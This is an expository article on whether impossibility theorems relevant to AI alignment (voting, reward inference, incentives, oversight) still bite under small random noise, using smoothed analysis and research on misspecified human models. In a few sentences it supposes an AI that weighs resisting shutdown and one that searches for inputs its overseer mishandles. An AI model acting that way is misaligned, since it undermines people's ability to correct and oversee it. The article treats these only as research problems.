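# Whether worst-case impossibility theorems in AI alignment survive small natural noise

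## Impossibility theorems, worst cases and small noise

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what people want. Some of the research is mathematical and has produced impossibility theorems, which prove that no method can meet all of a list of precisely stated demands in every allowed case. A case (or instance) is one complete example of whatever the theorem covers, such as a set of votes, one person's behaviour or a computer program.

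The theorems that bear on alignment come from four areas. The first is reward learning, where there are limits on what a machine can infer about people's values from their behaviour, even with unlimited data. The second is combining many people's rankings into one decision, where attractive standards of fairness conflict. The third is the design of incentives for human raters, who may gain by misreporting, and for AI systems, which may gain by avoiding shutdown. The fourth is oversight, which means checking a program, or an AI more capable than its checker, with limited time, communication and computing power.

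Most of these proofs exhibit a bad case, and some of those cases require an unlikely coincidence, such as an exact tie or a person whose habits happen to cancel perfectly. If a little randomness in people or in the world would remove the coincidence, the theorem is still true but may matter little in practice. If all the nearby cases are bad too, randomness doesn't help. Computer scientists had the same worry about their own worst cases decades ago and developed smoothed analysis to address it, which also applies here.

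### Why one contrived case proves the theorem

A problem is solvable if some method works on every case, so it is unsolvable if every method fails on at least one. A single failure is enough to rule out a method, however odd or rare the case.

A small theorem about voting illustrates this. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, sets out three demands on a voting rule. The outcome must not depend on which voter cast which ballot (anonymity), the winner must swap if the options swap names (neutrality), and the rule must always pick a single winner (resolvability). Suppose there are two voters, one who prefers a to b and one who prefers b to a, and the rule picks a. If the options swap names, the winner must now be b, by neutrality. But the swap only exchanges the two voters' ballots, so by anonymity the winner must still be a. The same argument works if the rule picks b,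 so no rule meets all three demands.

The proof is complete, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. Plain majority rule meets every demand when 1,001 voters choose between two options, because they can't tie. If there are 1,000 voters and each decides by tossing a fair coin, an exact tie occurs about 2.5% of the time.

Other bad cases are less sensitive to small noise. Suppose three voters rank three options as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so majority preference forms a circle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. If a thousand voters hold each ranking, every majority is 2,000 to 1,000, so the cycle remains when a few voters change their minds.

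A theorem of the form "for every method, there is a case" also allows the bad case to depend on the method. The two-voter tie is a bad case for every rule, but in many theorems the prover builds a different bad case for each method.

### Three ways to score a method

Let L(M, x) be a number that measures how badly method M does on case x, such as a running time, the size of an error, or 1 for failure and 0 for success. There are three standard ways to turn these numbers into a single score for M.

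| Analysis | Score of method M | Source of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | $\sup_{x} L(M,x)$ | An adversary picks x |
| Average-case | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\, L(M,x)$ | Chance draws x from a fixed distribution D |
| Smoothed | $\sup_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{g}\, L(M,\,x+\sigma g)$ | An adversary picks x, then random noise shifts it |

"Sup" (supremum) means the largest score, or the value that the scores approach if there is no largest one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random quantity written beneath it. In the smoothed formula, g is random noise of standard size, often drawn from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and σ is the amount of noise. The adversary is an imagined opponent who wants the method to do badly and must choose before the noise is added.

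The smoothed score lies between the worst-case and average-case scores. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, note that it becomes the worst-case score as σ shrinks to zero, and an average-case score once σ is so large that the noise swamps what the adversary chose. The interesting range is small σ, where the noise changes only the last few digits of the case and leaves its structure intact. The name comes from a picture that Spielman and Teng describe in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (a short survey that shares its title with the founding paper), in which they plot running time against input and then blur the plot slightly. The blur nearly removes a lone spike but hardly changes a broad plateau, and the smoothed score is the height of the tallest peak that remains.

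A newer version drops the two-step story. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, let the adversary choose a whole probability distribution, on condition that its density nowhere exceeds 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. The adversary can then favour a bad neighbourhood but cannot pile everything onto one point. If the bad cases fill a millionth of the space and σ is 0.01, the chance of hitting one is at most one in ten thousand. (They also allow an adversary who watches the method's earlier moves before choosing again, which is a harder opponent.)

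These formulas can be applied to quantities other than running time. Xia applies the smoothed formula to voting. The adversary chooses every voter's true preferences, with any correlation between them, and independent noise then turns each voter's preferences into the ranking they report.

### The simplex method

The founding example is George Dantzig's 1947 simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming, which means making a weighted sum as large as possible within linear limits. A factory deciding how much of each product to make with limited steel and labour faces a linear program. With d quantities to choose and n limits, the allowed choices typically form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in d dimensions. If there is a best choice, one can be found at a corner. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along edges to corners with larger sums until no neighbouring corner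 is better. If several neighbours are better, a "pivot rule" determines which one it moves to.

The simplex method is fast in practice. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, note that the number of steps on real problems grows roughly in proportion to the problem's dimensions. Yet in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed cube on which the method can visit every corner before it reaches the best one. A cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so in 50 dimensions the method can take about a million billion steps. Other researchers built similar worst cases for almost every deterministic pivot rule. As Haghtalab and colleagues remark, worst-case analysis taken literally implies that the simplex method should not be used at all, which is absurd.

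In the 1970s and 1980s, several mathematicians proved that the simplex method is fast on average over various kinds of random linear program. These results don't fully explain why the method is fast in practice, because a factory's constraints look nothing like random numbers. A method that is fast on average over all programs could still be very slow on programs similar to a factory's.

In work first presented in 2001, Spielman and Teng let an adversary choose any linear program, then added independent Gaussian noise to every number in its constraints. They proved that the expected number of steps of a particular simplex method is at most a polynomial in n, d and 1/σ. The intuition comes from the method's pivot rule, which projects the polytope onto a plane and follows the rim of its shadow, a polygon. The turns at a polygon's corners add up to 360 degrees, so a rim with very many corners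 must be almost flat at most of them. Noise makes nearly flat corners rare, so the method has few corners to follow.

The 2001 bound on the number of steps was polynomial but huge, with a factor of σ^−30, so halving the noise σ multiplied the bound by about a billion. Bach and Huiberts reduced that factor to σ^−1/2, so halving the noise now multiplies the bound by about 1.4. They also proved that no simplex method can do appreciably better in its dependence on the noise.

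The theorem is solid, but it may not explain why real simplex software is fast. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that in most practical linear programs fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, while Gaussian noise makes every zero entry non-zero. The Klee–Minty trap is fragile under Gaussian noise, but it survives if the noise changes only the non-zero entries. The trap contains a small number ε in many places, and for one common pivot rule it works whenever each ε lies between 0 and 1/2, whether or not they are equal. If every ε starts at 1/4, changing each one slightly still leaves an exponentially long walk.

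It is also unclear what the noise represents. Bach and colleagues find three interpretations in the literature (the rarity of bad inputs, rounding inside the computer, and measurement error) and object to each. On measurement error, they cite a test problem called PILOT4, where randomly changing the non-round coefficients of one constraint by 0.1% makes the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average. The coefficients are evidently related in ways that independent noise destroys. In alignment too, a claim that noise removes a bad case is only as strong as the evidence that this kind of noise occurs.

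In November 2026, Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI had released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture was that the length of the shortest walk between any two corners of a polytope is at most some fixed polynomial in n and d. Since it is false, no pivot rule can keep the walk polynomial in length in the worst case. This is an impossibility theorem for every pivot rule, whereas the older traps each defeated only particular rules.

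Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, nevertheless thinks the result's practical relevance is limited. One reason is that the smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10^19), according to an AI's estimate that Huiberts passes on. The better reason is that the impossibility depends on exact corners, which real solvers do not insist on. They deliberately shift the limits slightly, and Bach and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts takes expected polynomial time, under assumptions drawn from how real solvers work.

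### Rewards, policies and noisy choices

Several alignment theorems use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. An agent is in a state (a situation) and takes an action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action a in each state s, and researchers use it to represent what someone wants. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

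The visit counts of a policy, written N_π(s, a), are the number of times the agent takes action a in state s on average over a run. (For tasks with no natural end, later steps count for less, so that the totals stay finite.) The expected total reward of a policy is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} N_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Suppose a cleaning robot spends ten rounds in a kitchen, and each round it mops with probability 0.7 and otherwise waits. Its expected visit counts are 7 for mopping and 3 for waiting. With a reward of 2 for mopping and 0 for waiting, the expected total reward is 14. This total is linear in the visit counts. When there are finitely many states and actions, the visit counts that policies can achieve form a polytope, so finding the best policy is a linear program. Bach and Huiberts mention that some of the worst known inputs for the simplex method come from decision problems of this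 type.

A group's preference profile lists how each voter or rater ranks the options. The two-voter tie and the three-voter cycle above are both profiles.

People do not always choose what they prefer, and the usual way to model this is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that a person attaches to options A and B, the person picks A with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

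Two options with equal rewards are each chosen 50% of the time. If one option's reward is higher by 1, it is chosen 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. The scale of the rewards sets the amount of noise. If every reward is multiplied by ten, an option that was chosen 73% of the time is chosen almost every time. How often someone picks the worse option also shows how far apart the rewards are, whereas choices without errors would show only which reward is higher.

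### What natural noise could be

When a machine tries to learn a person's values, the person's answers contain natural noise. People misclick, get tired, and answer the same question differently on a bad day. A steady bias, such as a rater always overvaluing long answers, is not noise in this sense, because it shifts every judgement in the same direction and averaging cannot remove it.

In a vote, the noise could come from each voter's ranking, which wavers when two options are close, or from which people the organisers happened to sample. Xia's model assumes the noise is independent across voters. A news story that shifts everyone's mood at once would violate that assumption, although the model can still capture some of this shared shift because the adversary can correlate the voters' true preferences.

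Participants in incentive schemes act on noisy information. A rater deciding whether to slant a report is unsure what the other raters will say and how much the report will count, and an AI deciding whether to resist shutdown may have only a rough estimate of what would happen if it resisted or complied.

Small noise is harder to define for theorems about oversight. There is some randomness to work with, because the inputs a program receives in use vary from day to day and an overseer can choose at random which outputs to inspect. But the program itself is text, and changing one character at random may have no effect or may stop it from running. Neither outcome is much like a small measurement error, so anyone who wants to smooth a theorem about programs first has to decide what the noise disturbs. Also, if an AI searches for inputs that its overseer handles badly, those inputs are not drawn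 at random.

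## How to tell whether noise removes a bad case

Whether small noise removes a bad case depends on the cases around it. This is easiest to see in voting. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and a profile is the share of voters who hold each ranking. The six shares add up to 1, so any five determine the sixth, and each profile is a point in five-dimensional space. The distance between two profiles is the smallest share of voters who would have to change their rankings to turn one into the other.

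*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) uses this picture to explain why noise lets voting rules avoid some impossibility results but not others. Its model is a slightly restricted version of Xia's, with independent noise in each voter's ranking. The paper gives one condition under which a failure provably persists as the number of voters, n, grows, and another under which it provably fades. Both conditions concern the shape of the set of bad cases, so the reasoning carries over to other problems in which noise disturbs many separate parts.

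The examples below use one simple kind of noise. Each voter has a 10% chance of casting a random ballot instead of their own, with every ranking equally likely.

### Bad cases surrounded by bad cases

Suppose a profile is bad, and so is every profile within a distance r of it. Flanigan and colleagues proved that if the noise is small enough,

$$\Pr(\text{the profile is still bad after the noise}) \;\ge\; 1-e^{-r^{2}n/2}.$$

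"Small enough" means that each ranking changes with probability at most r/2. On average, at most a fraction r/2 of the voters change their rankings, but the profile can leave the ball of bad cases only if at least a fraction r do. Since the voters change independently, this is very unlikely when there are many of them, just as thousands of die rolls are very unlikely to produce twice as many sixes as expected. The exponential term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value.

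With 999 voters, the Condorcet cycle from the previous section has 333 for each of its three rankings. Every majority is 666 to 333, so reversing one requires more than a sixth of the voters to change their rankings, and r is 1/6. Noise replaces each ballot with a random one 10% of the time, and one random ballot in six matches the original, so a ranking changes with probability 10% × 5/6 = 1/12, which is r/2. The bound implies that the chance the cycle breaks is at most about one in a million.

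The real chance is far smaller. A voter who prefers a to b has a 95% chance of still doing so after the noise, and a voter who prefers b to a has a 5% chance of switching. The expected majority for a over b is 65%, or about 649 voters, with a standard deviation of 6.9. The majority reverses only if the number falls below 500, more than 20 standard deviations below the expected value. Even if half of all voters cast random ballots, the expected majorities are still 58%, about six standard deviations above 50%. The general bound is so loose because it allows for changes that all push the same way, whereas random ballots, on average, move a majority towards 50% but never past it.

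Flanigan and colleagues used simple counterexamples to find balls of bad cases in which voting rules fail several common fairness criteria. They suggest that this is a drawback of interpretability, because a voting rule that people can easily understand tends to treat similar profiles similarly.

Noise can push a profile on the edge of a bad region either into the region or out of it. Suppose 500 voters rank the options a, b, c; 250 rank them b, c, a; and 250 rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b by 750 to 250, b beats c by the same margin, and a ties with c. Noise creates a cycle if it tips the tie towards c, but not if it tips the tie towards a. Each outcome has a probability of about 47%, which gets closer to 50% as the number of voters grows. An adversary who could choose any profile would choose one deeper inside the region, so edges matter mainly when something limits the adversary's choice.

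### Bad cases on thin sheets

An exact tie between two options is a single equation that the shares must satisfy, so the tied profiles form a flat sheet with no volume, like a sheet of paper with no thickness. Flanigan and colleagues' other condition covers such cases. If all the bad cases lie in finitely many convex sets of zero volume, the probability of failure after noise is at most a constant divided by √n. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

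The proof compares the noisy profile with a Gaussian distribution. Each voter contributes a small random amount to the profile, and a sum of many independent contributions is nearly Gaussian. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the true and Gaussian probabilities of any convex set differ by at most a constant over √n. A Gaussian that spreads in every direction gives a zero-volume set probability zero, so the true probability of a convex set with zero volume is at most that constant over √n. The probability of landing in any of several such sets is at most the sum of their bounds.

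The noise has to spread in every direction because noise that only moved profiles along the sheet would never take them off it. Flanigan and colleagues ensure this by assuming that every ranking has some chance of appearing. The sets must also be convex and finite in number, because zero volume alone doesn't show that elections will miss a set. The shares in a real profile are always fractions, such as 333/999, so every election lands on a point whose coordinates are all fractions, even though such points have zero total volume.

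Now take 1,000 voters who are split 500 to 500 between two options. Half of all random ballots match the voter's own, so each vote flips with probability 5%. About 25 voters on each side flip, and the tie survives only if the numbers are exactly equal. The total for a has a standard deviation of 6.9 votes, and the chance that it lands exactly on 500 is

$$\frac{1}{6.9\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 6\%.$$

With 100,000 voters, the standard deviation is ten times larger than with 1,000, so the chance of a tie is about 0.6%. If 1,000 voters all toss fair coins, the chance is 2.5% rather than 6%, because more noise spreads the totals more widely. The adversary cannot raise the chance above 6% by choosing a different starting profile, because the spread is the same for every profile.

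Noise also removes bad cases that are only near a sheet, if they are near enough. Suppose a profile counts as bad whenever the total for a is within ten votes of half. A profile that starts at the tie remains bad 87% of the time with 1,000 voters, but only 12% of the time with 100,000. Independent noise typically moves a total by a multiple of √n votes, so with enough voters it usually moves the total out of any band whose width grows more slowly than √n.

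Coincidences that require several equations to hold at once are even less likely. Xia proved that each additional independent equation multiplies the probability by about 1/√n. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) shows that under many common voting rules, k options tie with a probability of order n^(−(k−1)/2) when all rankings are equally likely. The probability of a two-way tie therefore falls as 1/√n, and that of a three-way tie as 1/n.

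Reward functions are simpler in this respect, because a reward can be any number. After independent Gaussian noise disturbs two rewards, the chance that they are exactly equal is zero, even with only one person.

### Symmetries and exact demands

Two other kinds of theorem need different treatment, because disturbing the case doesn't help even though nobody has had to construct a special trap.

Some theorems hold in every case because of a symmetry. Suppose one person assigns a reward of 2 to tea and 0 to coffee, while another assigns 102 to tea and 100 to coffee. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both choose tea 88% of the time. A method that uses only their choices has to treat them alike, so if it must determine whether tea is worth more than 50, it will be wrong about one of them. Small noise in the rewards changes how often each person chooses tea, but adding 100 to all of a person's noisy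 rewards still leaves their choice probabilities the same. The only remedy is a different kind of evidence or a question whose answer doesn't change when all the rewards shift by the same amount.

A proof that uses a symmetry is not necessarily of this kind. It depends on how many cases the symmetry causes a problem for. The two-voter theorem in the previous section uses a symmetry in which the options swap names. The swap turns a result of 501 to 499 into 499 to 501, which is a different profile with a different winner, so there is no contradiction. It causes a problem only for exact ties, because it leaves those profiles unchanged. In the tea example, by contrast, adding 100 to the rewards leaves the observable choices unchanged for everyone.

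Other impossibility theorems depend on demanding an exact answer. Suppose a method must learn the exact difference between a person's rewards for tea and coffee from a thousand choices. Those choices can come out in only finitely many ways, while the difference could be any of infinitely many numbers, so every method that computes its answer from the choices is wrong for almost everyone. Adding noise to the person's rewards doesn't help, because the method is almost certainly wrong about the new rewards too. But if the answer only has to be within 0.1 of the true difference 95% of the time, about 2,000 choices are enough when that difference is around 1. For theorems like this, it makes more sense to relax the demand than to add noise to the case.

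A relaxed demand must still express what people originally wanted. Weak demands can also make an impossibility seem to disappear, as Flanigan and colleagues found with Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility theorem about voting. The theorem demands, among other things, that no voter be a dictator. A rule can technically meet this demand by ignoring voter 1 on a single profile and obeying voter 1 on all the others. Noise almost never produces that one profile, so the rule nearly always meets the theorem's other demands too. Flanigan and colleagues consider this escape unsatisfying.

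| Kind of theorem | Cases near a bad case | What small noise does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated bad cases | Almost all good | Makes failure rare | A 500–500 tie |
| Region of bad cases | All bad | Leaves the failure in place | A cycle in equal blocks |
| Every case | All have the same defect | Nothing | The zero point of a reward scale |
| Exact demand | Often bad as well | Usually nothing, but a small permitted error may help | An exact reward difference |

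### What the classification depends on

The same bad case can be isolated under one kind of noise but not under another, so the noise needs as much scrutiny as the theorem.

Whether noise removes a bad case depends first on what the noise disturbs. When 1,000 voters are evenly split, a few misclicks will probably break the tie in the ballots, but the voters are still evenly split in what they want, and the winner depends on who misclicked. That is good enough if the aim is a rule that always names a winner without favouring anyone in advance, but if the aim is to find out which option people prefer, the noise has only hidden the tie. Real uncertainty about what people want would be different, because it disturbs the preferences themselves.

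Both of Flanigan and colleagues' conditions also assume that noise is independent between people. They call this a strong assumption, and past elections give some reason to doubt it. If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, the chance that one voter decides a two-option election is about 0.8/√n. *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) compares this with a model in which a single random number between 0 and 1 sets every voter's chance of preferring option a. In that model the chance of deciding the election is 1/n, which for 100,001 voters is 0.001% instead of 0.25%. The paper also shows that the 1/√n rate holds when votes are correlated within small groups, such as families, but changes to 1/n when they are correlated within a fixed number of large blocs.

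Real elections resemble the model with large blocs. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-toss model on US and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/n. Le Breton and colleagues describe an earlier test by Lionel Penrose on 26 American presidential elections. If voters were independent, the squared margin of victory divided by the number of voters would average about 1, but Penrose found a much larger value.

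These findings don't refute the smoothed model, because election results also reflect shared changes in what voters want, which the adversary controls. But they do show that it matters whether a swing of opinion is treated as noise. Shared swings generally make exact ties even rarer, so independence is usually a cautious assumption for isolated bad cases. There are exceptions, such as a misprint that swaps the two names on every ballot, which leaves a 500–500 tie unchanged. For regions of bad cases, independence may give false confidence that the failure will persist, because the exponential bound relies on individual changes mostly canceling out. If a scandal turns 167 of the 666 voters who prefer a to b against a, that majority reverses and the cycle breaks. The same happens in a larger electorate if the scandal sways the same proportion of voters.

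The size of individual changes also matters. A random ballot is as likely to reverse a voter's ranking completely as to swap two neighbouring options, but people who waver mostly make small swaps. The constant in the 1/√n bound contains a factor of p^(−3/2), where p is the probability of the least likely change. If p is ten times smaller, it takes a thousand times as many voters to get the same bound.

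Flanigan and colleagues also studied the Mallows model, in which the probability of a new ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of options that the new and old rankings order differently. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values mean less noise. With six options and φ = 0.1, a complete reversal changes the order of all 15 pairs and has a probability below 10^(−15). The general bound would then require more than 10^45 voters, so it is useless here, although the failure might fade with far fewer voters.

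Whether noise removes a bad case depends on whether small swaps in the rankings affect the result. Under the veto rule, the option that the fewest voters rank last wins. Suppose 1,000 voters rank six options, all of them put a and b in the top two places, and each of the other four options has many last places. Then a and b tie with no last places each. Mallows noise with φ = 0.1 changes about 40% of the rankings but moves a or b to last place in almost none of them, so the tie survives at least 90% of the time. If instead 10% of the voters cast random ballots, far fewer rankings change, but a and b each get about 17 last places by chance, and the tie survives only about 7% of the time. Random ballots break the tie much more often because some of them move a or b from the top two places to last.

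Finally, the conditions describe what happens as the number of people grows, and 1/√n shrinks slowly. With 10% random ballots, the chance that a two-option tie survives doesn't fall to 0.1% until there are about 3.4 million voters. Ties can also be common when there are few voters and many options. Xia found that 31.3% of elections in real ranking data ended in ties under veto, largely because some elections had more options than voters.

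With only a few raters, an isolated bad case survives noise about as often as one surrounded by a region of bad cases. If four raters split two against two and each has a 10% chance of answering at random, the tie survives 82% of the time. If three raters form a Condorcet cycle, the cycle survives the same noise 77% of the time. With thousands of raters, noise would almost always break the tie but almost never the cycle.

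## Inferring values with a slightly wrong model of people

A machine that infers someone's values from their behaviour needs a model of how people turn what they want into what they do. Nobody has a perfect model of this, and several theorems show that a small error in the model can lead to a huge error in the inferred values. Some of these theorems depend on very unusual people, while others apply to everyone.

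### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The learner records what the person does in various situations. Its designer chooses a behavioural model, a rule that gives the probability of each action for every reward function the person might have. The learner then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable.

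Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee on 730 mornings out of 1,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward for tea is about 1 higher than the reward for coffee. But if the tea is on a nearer shelf and the person often takes whatever is closest, the model is wrong and the estimate is too high.

When choices have later consequences, designers often use the Boltzmann-rational model. It has the same form as Bradley–Terry but replaces the reward of an option with the total reward the person can expect after choosing it.

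Let θ stand for the unknown numbers in the reward function, such as the value of reaching a goal. If the assumed model gives action a in state s the probability $q_\theta(a\mid s)$, the learner's estimate from n recorded actions is

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

### A person built around the data

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong this estimate can be when the model is nearly right. Let $p_\theta$ be the person's real behaviour. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

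$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two match. If a person picks tea 73% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is about 0.002.

Their negative theorem is about actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any ε above zero, there is a possible person who diverges from the model by less than ε in every situation and for every reward. Yet the squared error in the estimate for that person is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two values of θ. Each recorded action must also be the person's most likely action in that situation, which excludes flukes.

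The "half" is slightly too strong. If θ lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the true value is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most a quarter. In general, the proof guarantees an error of only about a quarter, which is still very large.

The proof starts with an imaginary person who behaves exactly as the model predicts, and takes a true value θ* far from the learner's estimate. It then changes how the person behaves when their reward is θ*. In a tiny interval around each recorded action, it raises the probability density to the highest level that the model reaches anywhere. Outside these spikes, the behaviour stays the same apart from a slight rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1. A learner with the correct model would now infer θ*, because θ* makes the recorded actions most likely. The actual learner's model doesn't include the spikes, so its estimate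 doesn't change. If each interval has width δ, the n spikes cover a length of at most nδ. The divergence is at most proportional to that length, so a small enough δ brings it below ε.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice of a number a between 0 and 1. The reward is $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so a person with θ near 0 likes low numbers and a person with θ near 1 likes high ones. Suppose the learner sees the person choose 0.99. Under the Boltzmann model, that choice has a density of about 1.57 if θ is near 1 and 0.59 if θ is near 0, so the learner infers a value near 1. But this person's θ is near 0, so the error is almost as large as it could be. It arises because the model leaves out a quirk of people with θ below 0.001, who give 10⁹ times the normal weight to a tiny interval around 0.99.

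For the divergence to be as low as 0.01, the interval has to be less than a trillionth wide, and the person chooses a number inside it only about once in 2,000 times. The number 0.99 is technically their most likely choice, since no other number has a higher density, but they hardly ever choose it or anything close to it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such data may not represent what the person usually does.

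Watching the person for longer removes the problem. Of a thousand new choices, an average of 0.5 would fall in the interval. The rest would look almost exactly like those of an ordinary person with θ near 0, so the learner would correct its estimate. The theorem still applies to larger datasets, but only if the adversary puts a spike at every recorded action. With ten recorded actions and the same divergence, the chance that all ten would fall on spikes is about one in 10³³. The adversary designs the person after seeing the data, which smoothed analysis doesn't allow.

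Small errors in the person's choices also remove the quirk. If the person misses the number they aim for by about 0.001, the spike spreads out and raises the density at 0.99 only from 0.59 to about 0.79. Numbers near 0 have about twice that density, so 0.99 is no longer the most likely choice. This bad case therefore needs both an implausibly precise habit and a very unlikely sample.

### When a small error stays small

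Hong and colleagues also proved a positive theorem, in which the data come from the person at random:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,D\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The average on the right covers only the situations the person encounters. If the divergence halves, the bound on the squared error halves.

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, to curve downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. So once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again.

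With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. Let the learner's loss be the average of $-\log q_\theta$ over the person's actions. At the true value θ*, the loss exceeds the lowest loss possible for any model by exactly the divergence, so the loss at the learner's estimate is lower than at θ* by at most the divergence. The estimate minimizes the loss, which has curvature of at least c, so if θ* is at distance d from the estimate, the loss at θ* is higher by at least cd²/2. Therefore cd²/2 is at most the divergence, which gives the bound. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this argument needs it only for the model, where the designer can check it.

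The bound is useful only if c is not too small. In the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing tea. When someone nearly always chooses tea, the curvature is close to zero, and their choices reveal little about how much they prefer it. If the rewards for tea and coffee differ by at most 3, then c is 0.045, and a divergence of 0.002 limits the error in the estimated difference to about 0.3. If the rewards can differ by as much as 10, the limit is about 9, which is almost no guarantee.

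Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. The probability of moving up then has two peaks, and a small modelling error could make the learner pick the wrong one unless the person's other actions rule it out.

### Tests with simulated and real people

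Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases cause large errors by simulating people in three small gridworlds. A person could head for a distant goal worth θ or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance and took dangerous routes to the goal. Others cared too little about later rewards and stopped at the waypoint too readily. The learner inferred θ by assuming that everyone was noisily optimal. Its error grew with the size of the bias, but small divergences from this assumption produced only small errors.

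The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the player flew. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game and had a fixed level of skill while the learner watched. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies the harder case of a person who improves while being observed, and notes that several earlier methods for handling people's mistakes assume that people's behaviour stays fixed.

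Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten real players, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a program to imitate the ten players' combined behaviour and treated it as the true human. They then mixed this program with a near-optimal player in different proportions and used each mixture as the learner's model of the human. The error in the inferred position fell as the imitation program's share of the mixture rose.

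These experiments are good evidence that the spiked person is not typical, but weaker evidence about values in general, because each experiment had only one unknown number. The mixtures in the last experiment also moved straight towards the true behaviour, whereas researchers might in practice fix one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out.

### What counts as a small error in a reward

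Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, when several usually fit the data equally well. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this issue but set it aside; the next section covers it. Skalse and Abate also call log-concavity "rather opaque" and object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds.

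Their most important objection is to the measure of error. The ordinary distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they favour the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves a reward function a long way without changing which policies it favours. But a reward of 0.01 for tea and 0 for coffee is very close to a reward of 0 for tea and 0.01 for coffee, although the two favour opposite choices.

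Skalse and Abate instead use the STARC distance. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward function that can't affect how policies compare, such as a constant added to every reward, then rescale both functions to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For example, suppose one person's rewards for tea, coffee and water are 2, 1 and 0, and another's are 2, 0 and 1. They agree on the best drink but disagree about the other two, and the distance between their reward functions is 0.5.

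Some modelling errors do no harm by this measure. If a person is noisier than the Boltzmann model assumes, the learner gets the scale of the rewards wrong but still ranks every policy correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) also proves that a learner using this model identifies the optimal policies whenever the person's most likely actions are the best ones and every action has some chance of occurring, even if the model's probabilities are otherwise badly wrong. A small modelling error can make a wrong action the most likely one only if that action was already almost as likely as the best one.

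### People who barely care

Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a learner is safe whenever people's behaviour is within some small distance δ of the model's prediction. They prove that it is safe only if very different rewards always lead to noticeably different behaviour. If two very different rewards lead to almost the same behaviour, a person could follow the model except that their behaviour under those two rewards is swapped. This person would always stay close to the model's prediction, but the learner would mistake each of the two rewards for the other.

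They then prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward fails this test, however small δ is. The proof uses weak preferences. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and that someone who values coffee 0.01 more chooses tea 49.75% of the time. A modelling error of half a percentage point is enough for us to mistake one of these people for the other, although their reward functions have the largest possible STARC distance.

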